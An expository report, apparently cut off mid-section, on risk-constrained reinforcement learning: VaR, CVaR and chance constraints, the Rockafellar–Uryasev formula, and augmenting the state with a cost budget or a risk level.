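# Risk-constrained reinforcement learning with percentile criteria and chance constraints

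## What a limit on bad outcomes means in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns from repeated trial runs to make a sequence of decisions. The usual aim is the lowest expected cost or, with the sign reversed, the highest expected reward. Two programs with the same average cost can differ greatly in their worst runs, which may matter most in robotics or finance. Risk-constrained reinforcement learning still optimizes the average but adds a limit on the high-cost tail of the distribution. A chance constraint caps the probability that the total cost of a run reaches a stated amount. A constraint on conditional value-at-risk caps the average cost of the worst few per cent of runs.

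### Policies, trajectories and expected cost

The standard model for decision problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in some state, the decision-maker takes an action, and the next state and the cost depend only on the current state and action. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, and the action a direction of travel. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. A trajectory is one run of a policy from the start state to the end. The same policy can produce different trajectories because the outcomes of actions are random and the policy may also choose actions at random.

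Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, attach two costs to every step. One is the cost to minimise, such as travel time. The other is the constraint cost, such as damage. Adding each along a trajectory gives two totals:

G = Σ γᵏ C(xₖ, aₖ)  and  J = Σ γᵏ D(xₖ, aₖ)

Here xₖ and aₖ are the state and action at step k, C and D are the two step costs, and γ ≤ 1 is a discount factor, which gives later costs less weight when it is below 1. Chow and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, bounded step costs, and a fixed maximum length for every run, which in practice is a time-out. The cumulative cost J is a random variable, so each policy has a distribution of J, and anyone setting a limit on J has to specify which feature of that distribution it applies to.

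Most work on safe reinforcement learning requires the mean cost E[J] to be at most a limit d. An MDP with such a constraint is called a constrained MDP. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) say this form is popular because the constraint has the same structure as the objective, so the theory and algorithms for one carry over to the other. Several widely used algorithms, including constrained policy optimisation, are based on this form.

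A limit on expected cost is a weak safety requirement. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, asks of a constraint on structural safety or bankruptcy, "who would be satisfied with it only being fulfilled on the average?" Expectations suit long-running operations in which good and bad periods offset each other, but a robot wrecked by a fall down a stairwell has no later good periods to offset the loss. Limiting expected cost can differ from limiting actual cost even when costs are averaged over time within a single run. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* compares a limit that the time-average cost must meet with probability one to a limit on its expected value. It finds that the two are equivalent for certain classes of MDP but lead to different feasible and optimal policies in many others.

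Requiring J ≤ d with probability one is the opposite extreme. It gives full protection, but there may be no policy that satisfies it, or only policies that do very poorly on the main objective. Rockafellar gives the example of a building that has to withstand earthquakes. No design can guarantee that it will, so the engineer has to decide how much risk is tolerable. A percentile constraint is one way to specify that amount.

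### Value-at-risk and the chance constraint

Fix a confidence level α, for example 0.95. The value-at-risk (VaR) of J is the smallest value that J stays at or below with probability at least α:

VaR(J) = min { z : P(J ≤ z) ≥ α }

The value-at-risk, VaR(J), is the α-percentile of the cost J. If VaR(J) is 7 at α = 0.95, then at least 95% of runs have a cost of 7 or less.

The limit VaR(J) ≤ d is equivalent to the chance constraint P(J ≤ d) ≥ α. If P(J ≤ d) ≥ α, then d belongs to the set whose minimum defines VaR(J), so VaR(J) ≤ d. Conversely, at least a fraction α of runs have a cost J no greater than VaR(J), so if VaR(J) ≤ d, then P(J ≤ d) ≥ α. The constraint can also be written P(J > d) ≤ 1 − α, where the tail fraction 1 − α is the violation probability δ, the largest acceptable probability of exceeding the limit.

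Chow and colleagues write the chance constraint as P(J ≥ d) ≤ δ, which counts a run that costs exactly d as a violation, whereas a VaR limit of d allows it. The two constraints are equivalent when J = d has probability zero, but they can differ when costs are discrete. With whole-number costs, for example, P(J ≥ 10) ≤ 0.05 is equivalent to VaR(J) ≤ 9 at level 0.95.

A constraint on J can also limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. If D is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 1, then J counts the steps spent in unsafe states, and the constraint is P(J ≥ 1) ≤ δ. Wachi and colleagues list this as the joint chance constraint, which is common in control theory, and note that most authors approximate it because it is hard to solve directly.

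### Three policies, and the average of the tail

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst 1 − α fraction of outcomes. The three invented policies below show how it differs from the mean and from VaR. All figures use α = 0.95.

| Policy | Cost of a run | Mean | P(J ≥ 10) | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 with probability 0.9, 10 with probability 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 10 | 10 |
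| C | 1 with probability 0.96, 100 with probability 0.04 | 4.96 | 0.04 | 1 | 80.2 |

Policy B has the lowest mean cost, so anyone comparing only averages will choose it, although a tenth of its runs cost 10. Under the chance constraint P(J ≥ 10) ≤ 0.05, policy B fails and C passes, because only 4% of C's runs reach 10. Those runs cost 100 each, and C would still satisfy the constraint if they cost a million. Policy C's VaR is 1, since 96% of its runs cost 1.

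The worst 5% of policy C's outcomes consist of the 4% that cost 100 and a further 1% that cost 1, so its CVaR is (0.04 × 100 + 0.01 × 1) / 0.05 = 80.2. The calculation splits the block of runs that cost 1, using only enough of them to fill the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, introduced this splitting to make the definition work for discrete costs. Averaging all outcomes at or above the VaR would be wrong here, because it includes every run and gives the mean, 4.96. Averaging only the outcomes strictly above the VaR would also be wrong, because it leaves out the further 1% and gives 100. For continuous distributions all three calculations agree, which is why many papers describe CVaR simply as the expected cost given that the cost is at least VaR.

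Splitting also keeps CVaR from jumping when the confidence level changes. When α rises from 0.95 to just over 0.96, the VaR of policy C jumps from 1 to 100, while its CVaR rises continuously from 80.2 to 100. Rockafellar and Uryasev regard the jump in VaR as a serious defect in a number on which institutions stake large sums, and the same concern applies to a designer who chose 0.95 because it is customary.

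The confidence level α also determines where a limit on CVaR falls between two constraints described earlier, a limit on the average cost and a guarantee about every run. CVaR approaches the mean cost as α falls to 0 and the worst possible cost as α rises to 1.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Computing CVaR from its definition means finding the percentile, then averaging beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev replaced both steps with one minimisation:

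CVaR(J) = min over ν of { ν + E[(J − ν)⁺] / (1 − α) }

The notation (J − ν)⁺ means the amount by which J exceeds ν, or zero if it doesn't. The threshold variable ν can be any real number.

For policy C with ν = 1, only the runs with a cost of 100 exceed the threshold, each by 99, so the expected excess is 0.04 × 99 = 3.96. Dividing by 0.05 gives 79.2, and adding ν gives 80.2, as before. Other thresholds give larger values, such as 99.2 for ν = 0, 90 for ν = 50 and 100 for ν = 100.

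The minimum falls at the VaR for a reason that a small change in ν brings out. Raising ν by one unit adds one to the first term. It also removes one unit of excess from every run that costs more than ν, which lowers the second term by P(J > ν) / (1 − α). The net slope is

1 − P(J > ν) / (1 − α) = (P(J ≤ ν) − α) / (1 − α)

When less than a fraction α of runs have a cost of ν or less, the slope is negative, so raising ν lowers the function. Once the fraction reaches α, the slope is zero or positive, and raising ν no longer lowers it. The function therefore first reaches its minimum at the smallest ν with P(J ≤ ν) ≥ α, which is the definition of VaR. For policy C, the slope is −19 just below 1 and 0.2 between 1 and 100, so the minimum is at ν = 1.

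Occasionally more than one ν minimises the curve. Suppose a policy has a cost of 1 with probability 0.95 and 100 with probability 0.05. Every ν from 1 to 100 then gives the minimum value, 100, which is the CVaR. The VaR is the smallest of these ν, which is 1.

Such cases matter when learning from samples. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, estimate CVaR, which they call expected shortfall, by drawing many outcomes, sorting them, and averaging the worst 1 − α fraction. This estimate converges to the true value with probability one for any distribution. The sample percentile at the same level may not converge. In the flat case above, it keeps switching between 1 and 100 no matter how many runs one collects.

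### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure of financial risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. Stated for costs, they are as follows:

- If one cost is never higher than another, its risk is not higher either.
- Adding a certain cost c to every outcome raises the risk by exactly c.
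- Multiplying all costs by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
- The risk of a sum of two costs is at most the sum of their separate risks.

CVaR is coherent. VaR has the first three properties and lacks the last, which goes by the name of subadditivity.

Two independent copies of policy C show the failure. Each copy has a VaR of 1. The probability that at least one copy costs 100 is 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, which is more than 5%, so the VaR of their combined cost is 101, far above the sum of their VaRs, 2. The CVaR of the combined cost is about 104.2, well below the sum of their CVaRs, 160.4. If a designer sets a CVaR limit for each of two robots, the sum of the limits is a valid CVaR limit for the pair, but separate VaR limits give the designer almost no information about the pair.

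Subadditivity and scaling together make a measure convex, and convex problems are much easier to optimise. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that if the cost is a convex function of the decision, so is its CVaR, assuming the decision does not alter the probabilities of the random events. This assumption is reasonable in portfolio choice because an ordinary investor does not move the market. In an MDP, the policy determines which trajectories are likely, so the theorem does not apply directly. The minimisation formula still holds because it concerns one fixed distribution at a time.

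In finance, coherence settles or nearly settles the choice in favour of CVaR, because a loss of 100 is plainly worse than a loss of 10. Coherence is less decisive where every failure is about equally bad. Chow and colleagues recommend the chance constraint for problems with a well-defined failure state, such as a robot's collision with an obstacle. In those problems, measuring the size of the violation would add little. The chance constraint is also easier to explain to a regulator or a customer. Where violations vary in size, the case of policy C seems a sufficient reason to prefer CVaR.

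At the same limit, a CVaR constraint is more cautious than a VaR constraint. CVaR is never smaller than VaR, so a policy with CVaR(J) ≤ d also satisfies P(J > d) ≤ 1 − α. The converse is false, since policy C satisfies the second condition but not the first. Policy B again falls exactly on the boundary when the limit is 10, because its CVaR is 10. J equals 10 in a tenth of its runs and never exceeds 10.

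### Where the problem came from

Research on risk in MDPs dates back to at least 1972, when Howard and Matheson replaced the expected cost with the expectation of an exponential of the cost, which gives bad runs more weight. How much more depends on a parameter that is hard to choose. Others used the variance of the total cost. Filar, Krass and Ross (1995) studied percentile performance, and in 2000 Rockafellar and Uryasev published the CVaR formula for continuous losses in a paper on portfolio choice. *Risk-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Borkar and Jain, 2014) made CVaR a constraint in an MDP and gave an iterative offline algorithm and a variant that learns. The paper by Chow and colleagues, whose journal version appeared in 2018, covered both CVaR and chance constraints and gave learning algorithms for each.

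The phrase "percentile criterion" has a second meaning in the same literature. Delage and Mannor (2010) take percentiles over uncertainty about the model, because the parameters of an MDP are usually estimated from data and a policy's actual performance may differ from what the designer expected. Chow and colleagues take percentiles over the outcomes of a policy in a single fixed MDP, whose parameters are treated as known. Neither kind of guarantee implies the other. For example, policy C meets its 5% chance constraint if the probability of a cost of 100 is 0.04, as estimated, but breaks it if the true probability is 0.06. An analysis that treats the estimate as exact cannot detect this violation.

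### The two problems in full

A limit on risk alone would be easy to meet in many settings by doing nothing useful. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* puts the point from both sides: maximising the expected payoff ignores rare catastrophes, and keeping the probability of catastrophe below a threshold leaves the payoff out of account. The constrained problems combine the two aims. Let θ stand for the adjustable parameters of the policy, such as the weights of a neural network. The CVaR-constrained problem is

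minimise E[G] over θ, subject to CVaR(J) ≤ d

and the chance-constrained problem is

minimise E[G] over θ, subject to P(J ≥ d) ≤ δ

Chow and colleagues use a discount factor γ below 1 in the CVaR problem because they have finance and marketing in mind, where earlier costs usually count for more. For the chance constraint they set γ = 1, since in engineering a collision an hour from now is as bad as one now. Either choice of γ would work in either problem. Their notation differs from this report's. They write β for the cost limit in the CVaR problem, but in the chance constraint they write α for the cost limit and β for the probability.

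The chance constraint is already an expectation, because P(J ≥ d) is the average of a quantity that equals 1 on runs that reach d and 0 on the rest. The CVaR constraint contains a minimisation over ν, which looks awkward: it seems that one must solve for the best ν afresh every time the policy changes. In fact one can hand ν to the optimiser as an extra decision variable:

minimise E[G] over θ and ν, subject to ν + E[(J − ν)⁺] / (1 − α) ≤ d

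The two versions allow exactly the same policies. If a policy has CVaR(J) ≤ d, setting ν to the VaR of J makes the left-hand side of the new constraint equal CVaR(J), so the new constraint holds. Conversely, if the new constraint holds for some policy and some ν, the left-hand side at that ν is at most d. CVaR(J) is the minimum of the left-hand side over all ν, so it is also at most d. Since ν does not appear in the objective, the best policies are the same too.

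A poor choice of ν can only make the constraint stricter. Policy C, for example, has a CVaR of 80.2, which is acceptable under a limit of 85. The constraint holds with ν = 1, but with ν = 50 the left-hand side is 90 and the policy appears to fail. No value of ν can make an unacceptable policy appear to pass, so an algorithm that is still searching for ν can only err by rejecting acceptable policies, provided that its estimate of the expectation is accurate. That accuracy is hard to achieve when the expectation depends on rare runs. When the CVaR is below the limit, the optimiser also doesn't need to find the VaR exactly. For policy C with a limit of 85, any ν from about 0.75 to 25 satisfies the constraint.

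### The multiplier as a price

Learning algorithms are better at minimising one quantity than at minimising one while respecting a limit on another. The usual device is to put a price on breaking the limit. The price is the Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, and the combined score for the CVaR problem is

L(θ, ν, λ) = E[G] + λ ( ν + E[(J − ν)⁺] / (1 − α) − d )

The term in brackets is the amount by which the policy exceeds its limit, and it is negative when the policy is under the limit. Suppose that G is travel time, and that policy A takes 5 minutes on average and policy B takes 3. With ν at its best value for each, policy A is 3 minutes under the CVaR limit and policy B is 5 minutes over. At λ = 0, A scores 5 and B scores 3, so the faster but riskier policy B is preferred because its score is lower. At λ = 1, A scores 2 and B scores 8, so A is preferred. The preference changes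 at λ = 0.25, where the scores are equal.

The right value of the penalty weight λ isn't known in advance, so the algorithm adjusts it. It raises λ while the policy violates the constraint and lowers λ, though never below zero, while the policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. Meanwhile, it changes θ and ν to reduce the score at the current λ. Chow and colleagues write this as a maximisation over λ of a minimum over θ and ν. They look for a saddle point, where no small change in θ or ν lowers the score and no change in λ raises it. A policy at such a point is locally optimal for the constrained problem, meaning that it meets the limit and no nearby policy that also meets it has a lower expected cost. They also assume that at least one policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare.

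With a limit on the expected cost, and the same discount factor for G and J, E[G] + λE[J] is the expected total of the step cost C + λD. Minimising it is an ordinary MDP problem that any standard method can solve. Wachi and colleagues point to this identity as the basis of the Lagrangian methods. The excess (J − ν)⁺ cannot be split into step costs in this way. With ν = 10 and no discounting, a step that costs 5 adds nothing to the excess if the run has cost 2 so far, and adds 5 if the run has already cost 12. The right action can therefore depend on the run's cost so far, which the state of the original MDP does not record.

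## Adding the cost so far to the state

An agent that minimises expected total cost can ignore the cost so far, because it adds the same constant to every remaining option. When the tail of the total cost distribution is constrained, the agent does need to know the cost so far, and the standard solution is to add it to the state. This turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP, though a much larger one.

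### A two-step example

Suppose a run has two steps. The first costs 0 or 4 with equal probability and leads to the same state either way. In that state, the agent chooses between a safe action, which costs 2, and a gamble, which costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 6 with probability 0.1. The limit on the total cost is 5.

A policy that depends only on the current state must choose actions the same way in both kinds of run. If it always takes the safe action, every run that began with a cost of 4 ends with a total of 6, so it breaks the limit with probability 0.5. If it always gambles, it breaks the limit only when the gamble costs 6, which happens with probability 0.1. Choosing between the actions at random gives a probability between these two, so 0.1 is the lowest that a policy without memory can achieve.

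A policy that can depend on the first cost can take the safe action after a cost of 0, for a total of 2, and the risky action after a cost of 4, when the safe action would certainly exceed the limit. This policy violates the limit with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If δ = 0.05, the constraint is feasible only if the policy can use the first cost.

| After a cost of 0 | After a cost of 4 | Mean | P(J > 5) | CVaR (α = 0.95) |
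|---|---|---|---|---|
| gamble | gamble | 2.6 | 0.10 | 10 |
| safe | gamble | 3.3 | 0.05 | 10 |
| gamble | safe | 3.3 | 0.55 | 6 |
| safe | safe | 4.0 | 0.50 | 6 |

A CVaR constraint also requires memory here, but for the opposite behaviour. With a CVaR limit of 6, the acceptable policy with the lowest mean cost gambles after 0 and plays safe after 4, because a gamble after 4 risks a total of 10 and CVaR accounts for the size of the excess. Without memory, only the policy that always plays safe meets this limit, and its mean cost is 4 instead of 3.3.

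### Time inconsistency

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes the underlying difficulty as time inconsistency, meaning that under the same criterion, one action can be riskier than another at one time and less risky at a different time. Suppose the agent in the example reaches the second step and applies the limit of 5 to only the remaining cost. It plays safe, because the safe action never breaks that limit and the gamble sometimes does. But the best plan from the start of the run is to gamble if the first step cost 4, because how cautious the agent should be depends on the cost so far. An agent that reassessed the risk at the second step would abandon this plan and break the limit on total cost in half of all runs.

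Ordinary dynamic programming fails for the same reason. It works backwards from the last step and assumes that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal for the problem that remains. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011), which uses another name for CVaR, gives a small example where this assumption fails for policies that see only the current state. In the starting state, the agent can wait or incur a cost of 0.5 to end all further costs. Waiting has no immediate cost, but half the time it leads to a state that costs 1 at every later step. The discount factor is 0.4. With α = 0.5, CVaR is the average cost of the worse half of the runs.

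Over two steps, waiting twice costs 0.4 in the worse half of the runs and 0 in the better half. Waiting and then paying costs 0.4 in the worse half and 0.2 in the better half. Both plans have a CVaR of 0.4, and both are optimal because paying at once costs 0.5. With one step left, paying costs 0.5 and waiting costs nothing, so the second plan ends with a bad decision. CVaR leaves out the extra cost because it falls in the better half. A calculation that starts from the last step cannot determine which half a run will belong to.

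### Why the running total is enough memory

Bäuerle and Ott proved that a policy can minimise CVaR using only the current state, the time and the accumulated cost. It does not need the full history, which is useful because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. Their proof covers bounded costs over a finite or infinite number of steps, under mild technical conditions that ensure a best action exists.

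The argument starts from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Minimising CVaR over policies means minimising over both the policy and the threshold ν, and the two minimisations can go in either order:

min over policies of CVaR(J) = min over ν of { ν + (min over policies of E[(J − ν)⁺]) / (1 − α) }

With ν fixed, the inner problem is to minimise the expectation of a known function of the total cost. Suppose ν = 5 and two runs reach the same state at the same time by different routes, each with a cost so far of 4. The same probabilities apply to both from then on, and in both any further cost beyond 1 counts as excess. The best continuation is therefore the same for both, so the agent doesn't need to remember the route.

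The idea is older than its use for CVaR. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues trace a similar, undiscounted running total to work by Kreps in 1977 in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025). They call it "stock" and show that it works for many other criteria that depend on the distribution of the total.

### Building the augmented MDP

Chow and colleagues apply the construction to the CVaR-constrained problem, where C is the cost in the objective and D is the cost in the constraint. For fixed values of the threshold ν and the multiplier λ, the construction has three steps.

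1. Add a number s to the state, the remaining budget, and set it to ν at the start.
2. After each step, subtract the constraint cost and divide by the discount factor: s′ = (s − D(x, a)) / γ.
3. Charge C(x, a) at every step as before, and at the end of the run charge λ(−s)⁺ / (1 − α).

Dividing by γ keeps the budget in the same units as the next step's cost. With ν = 5 and γ = 0.9, a first cost of 4 leaves (5 − 4) / 0.9 ≈ 1.11, and a second cost of 2 leaves (1.11 − 2) / 0.9 ≈ −0.99. The final charge comes two steps after the start, so the overshoot of 0.99 is discounted to 0.81 × 0.99 ≈ 0.8. The total discounted cost, J = 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.8, exceeds ν by the same amount. In general, the budget after T steps is (ν − J) / γᵀ, so the discounted final charge is λ(J − ν)⁺ / (1 − α).

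The expected total cost in the augmented MDP is therefore E[G] + λE[(J − ν)⁺] / (1 − α), which is the Lagrangian score apart from the constant λ(ν − d). It is an ordinary sum of step costs, and the lowest achievable value V satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of its possible successors:

V(x, s) = min over a of { C(x, a) + γ Σ P(x′ | x, a) V(x′, (s − D(x, a)) / γ) }

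The sum runs over the possible next states x′. At the end of the run, V equals the final charge. Chow and colleagues write the equation for a given policy, with an average over the policy's actions instead of the minimum. If runs can end in a time-out, the state should also include the number of steps taken.

A penalty that arrives only at the end is hard to learn from, because the algorithm must work out which of many earlier steps caused it. The problem is worse in an infinite run, which has no end. Bäuerle and Ott's equation for minimising CVaR then contains no cost term, so a value of zero everywhere solves it. Their theorem excludes this solution by admitting only functions that grow without limit as the budget falls. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that zero is the only bounded solution, so an algorithm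 that starts from a table of zeros stays at zero.

Their repair spreads the penalty over the steps of the run. Written in terms of costs, each step adds (D − s)⁺ − (−s)⁺, the part of that step's cost beyond the budget. With a budget of 5, a cost of 4 adds nothing and leaves 1. A cost of 6 then adds 5, and every later cost counts in full. For any ν ≥ 0, the discounted penalties add up to (J − ν)⁺. Including the budget in the state therefore allows the excess to be split into step costs, which was impossible in the original MDP. The new equation has a single bounded solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any bounded starting point.

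### Choosing the threshold

Solving the augmented MDP gives the best policy for one value of ν, but the best ν still has to be found. For a fixed policy, the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression is convex in ν, so a simple downhill search finds its minimum. If the policy changes with ν, the function to minimize is the lowest of several convex curves at each ν, and this function need not be convex.

In the two-step example, if the aim is to minimise CVaR alone at α = 0.95, the lowest achievable value of the expression is 10 for every ν from 4 to about 5.56. It then falls to 6 at ν = 6 and rises again. A search that starts at ν = 5 and moves in small steps finds no change in the value, so it may stop there with the policy that plays safe after 0 and gambles after 4. That policy has a CVaR of 10, although another policy achieves 6.

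Bäuerle and Ott call the practical computation "quite hard" because evaluating each ν means solving an MDP. However, ν is only the starting value of the budget, so a table that covers all budgets contains the answer for every ν, and a program can compare those answers. Muni and colleagues use this to obtain policies for a range of risk levels from one run of their algorithm.

Bäuerle and Ott test the method on a gambler who starts with 5 units, plays five games and wins each with probability 0.8. The gambler chooses each stake, and the cost is a constant minus the final capital. The best policy stakes everything every time at α = 0.123, ending with 0 or 160 units, and never bets at α = 0.975. At α = 0.492, the best policy's final capital averages 12.31 units over about the worst 51% of simulated runs, compared with 0 for staking everything and 5 for never betting.

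### The version for chance constraints

A chance constraint has no threshold to search for, because the limit d is given. The budget starts at d, and the final charge is λ if the run has used up its budget and zero otherwise. Chow and colleagues count a cost of exactly d as a violation, so they charge λ when s ≤ 0. With no discounting, the Bellman equation is

V(x, s) = min over a of { C(x, a) + Σ P(x′ | x, a) V(x′, s − D(x, a)) }

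and at the end of the run V is λ if s ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. The Lagrangian score is V at the starting state with budget d, minus λδ. To allow a cost of exactly d, one charges λ only when s < 0.

In the two-step example, the agent reaches its decision with a budget of 5 or 1, and no run costs exactly 5, so the two versions agree. Suppose the objective cost equals the constraint cost. With a budget of 1, the safe action scores 2 + λ and the gamble scores 0.6 + 0.1λ, so the agent gambles for every λ. With a budget of 5, the safe action scores 2 and the gamble's score is unchanged, so the agent gambles if λ is below 14 and plays safe if it is above 14. The equation therefore recovers the policy with memory when λ is above 14.

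The tie at λ = 14 matters if the designer allows a violation probability of 0.075. The policy that always gambles exceeds this limit. The policy that plays safe after a cost of 0 and gambles after 4 stays below it, at a mean cost of 3.3. Tossing a coin after 0 and gambling after 4 meets the limit exactly and lowers the mean cost to 2.95. Chow and colleagues cite Bäuerle and Ott for the claim that a deterministic policy with this memory is optimal under a CVaR constraint. The memory is still sufficient under the constraint, because the objective is a sum of step costs and needs no record of its own, but an optimal policy may need to randomise. With a CVaR limit of 8 in the same example, the best policy also tosses a coin, this time after a cost of 4.

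### How many values the budget can take

Adding the cost so far enlarges the state space. If every step has a cost of 0 or 1, a run of 20 steps has only 21 possible totals without discounting. With γ = 0.9, the total also depends on when the costs occur, so there are 2²⁰ possible totals, more than a million. If costs vary continuously, the budget is continuous too, even when the original MDP has only a few states.

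This growth is limited in some problems. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), the budget is the number of unsafe events the agent is still allowed, and it falls by one with each event. If three events are allowed, the new state space needs only four copies of the original, plus a failure state. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps only the pairs of state and accumulated cost that the agent could reach without exceeding the limit.

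In other problems, the state already determines the cost so far. The gambler's capital and the number of games played are enough to calculate it, so the budget adds no information. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) proves more generally that if the payoff depends only on the state and time at which the agent stops, some optimal stopping rule uses only the state and time.

The added variable increases the computation needed more than the data needed. The agent can calculate the next budget by subtraction once it has seen the cost, so it doesn't have to explore to learn how the budget changes. Muni and colleagues use this in Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action from experience. After each observed step, their algorithm updates the entries for every budget level, as though the run had started with each possible budget in turn. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement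 Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) makes a similar point about exploration. When the distribution of rewards is known, the simpler of its two exploration bonuses doesn't depend on the budget.

A neural network can take the budget as another numerical input, which removes the need for a table. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained such an agent on the video game Pong. They could make the same trained agent aim for different final scores by changing the initial stock.

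### Rounding the budget

Tabular methods usually restrict the budget to a grid. This makes the augmented state space finite, so value iteration or a linear program can handle it. The direction of rounding determines whether a policy that meets the limit on the grid also meets the original limit.

In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) round the starting budget d down and each step's cost up to whole multiples of a grid width η. The rounded budget is b units, where b is the largest integer with bη ≤ d. A step that costs c is charged w units, where w is the smallest integer with wη ≥ c. If a run stays within the rounded budget, its charges add up to at most b units, so its true cost is at most bη ≤ d. Every run that breaks the true limit therefore also breaks the rounded one, so the rounded violation probability is at least as high as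 the true one.

Rounding costs down would remove this guarantee. With a limit of 5 and a grid width of 0.5, five steps that cost 1.2 each have a true total of 6. Rounding down records each step as 1.0, so the run appears to cost exactly 5.

With discounting, Lu and Yi must also handle costs that continue forever. They reserve a small part of the limit for costs after a cut-off time, which they choose so that those costs cannot exceed the reserve. If no step costs more than 1 and γ = 0.95, a reserve of 0.1 requires a cut-off at 106 steps. The agent then tests the total cost of the first 106 steps against the reduced limit.

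Safe rounding rejects some acceptable policies. Four steps of 1.2 cost 4.8, which is within a limit of 5. On a grid of width 0.5, the starting budget is 10 units and each step rounds up to 3, so the run appears to cost 6 and fails. On a grid of width 0.1, the budget is 50 units and each step uses 12, so the run passes. Lu and Yi point out that the problem arises when a policy's total cost often falls just below the limit, and that it can arise even when the transition probabilities are known. Policies designed to use their whole budget fit this description.

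For a fixed policy without discounting, rounding each step's cost up adds at most η per step, and so at most Tη to the total cost of a run of T steps. Because CVaR is coherent, the CVaR of the rounded total cost lies between the true CVaR and the true CVaR plus Tη.

Muni and colleagues round the budget down in one calculation and up in another, which gives a pessimistic and an optimistic bound on the best achievable CVaR. The policy from the pessimistic calculation performs at least as well as the pessimistic bound. In their test, a simulated robot crossed a map on which each move cost 1 and entering a crater cost 10. The gap between the bounds narrowed as the budget grid became finer. With 5,000 budget levels, the robot switched to a longer route away from the craters as the tail fraction shrank.

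Some researchers round in the optimistic direction. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and Wang and colleagues round rewards up, which corresponds to rounding costs down. They aim to come close to the best CVaR, so a small optimistic error is harmless if they can bound it. Someone who must satisfy a limit would first have to tighten the limit by the size of that error. In both papers, the agent acts in the original environment and rounds each reward only in its own record of the total.

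A finer grid reduces the error but increases computation. In the algorithm of Wang and colleagues, planning time grows with 1/η², so halving the grid width quadruples it. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) confirm in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that dynamic programs based on the accumulated total are correct, but note that researchers have considered them inefficient in practice. The range of the budget also depends on the scale of the costs and the length of the run. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, which is one advantage of carrying it instead.

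## Dividing the risk level among the next states

Risk levels have the same range in every problem, so one grid of levels would work for all of them. This convenience led researchers to a second kind of dynamic program, which carries the risk level in the state instead of the cost so far. The method is correct for VaR but gives wrong answers for CVaR, where it first became popular. Most of the work below minimises a risk measure alone, but a method that computes the lowest achievable CVaR incorrectly is also unreliable for checking whether any policy can meet a CVaR limit.

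### How the tail divides

Let y be the tail fraction, which starts at 1 − α, and write CVaR(J; y) for the average cost over the worst fraction y of runs. Suppose the first step leads to state i with probability pᵢ. Some next states contribute more runs to the tail than others. If a fraction yᵢ of the runs through state i belongs to the tail, then Σ pᵢyᵢ = y. Pflug and Pichler, in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2016, proved that

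CVaR(J; y) = max over divisions of Σ (pᵢyᵢ / y) CVaR(J | i; yᵢ)

A division is any choice of fractions yᵢ between 0 and 1 with Σ pᵢyᵢ = y. The weight pᵢyᵢ / y is the share of the tail that passes through state i. The formula takes a maximum because the tail consists of the worst runs, so no other selection of the same size has a higher average cost.

Hau and colleagues give a short proof using an equivalent definition of CVaR as the highest expected cost under any reweighting of the outcomes that multiplies no probability by more than 1/y. One can reweight in two stages, first setting the total weight of each next state and then dividing it among the outcomes that follow. The second stage is also a CVaR calculation at level yᵢ.

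In the two-step example from the previous section, the first step costs 0 or 4 with equal probability, and a policy that always gambles then incurs a cost of 6 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.95, the tail consists of the runs that cost 4 and then 6, which are a tenth of the runs that began with a cost of 4. The risk level therefore rises from 0.05 to 0.1 after a cost of 4 and falls to 0 after a cost of 0. The formula gives (0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05) × 10 = 10, the correct CVaR.

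In 2015 Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone built an algorithm on this formula, now known as CVaR value iteration. It adds y to the state and looks for the best action against the worst division:

V(x, y) = min over a of { D(x, a) + γ max over divisions of Σ P(x′ | x, a) (y′ / y) V(x′, y′) }

Here y′ is the level that the division assigns to x′, and V is zero at the end of the run. A second apparent advantage, besides the fixed grid, was that a single table would hold the best policy for every starting risk level. Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone argued that the recursion finds the optimal policy if the grid is fine enough. Others extended the method to further settings, and one group applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles.

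### A one-step counterexample

Hau and colleagues refuted the optimality claim with a single-step MDP. They state it in rewards, but the signs are reversed here to give costs, so a negative cost is a gain. A run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 has one action, with a cost of −10. State 1 has a safe action with a cost of 0 and a gamble with a cost of 50 with probability 0.4 and −100 with probability 0.6. The tail fraction is 0.5.

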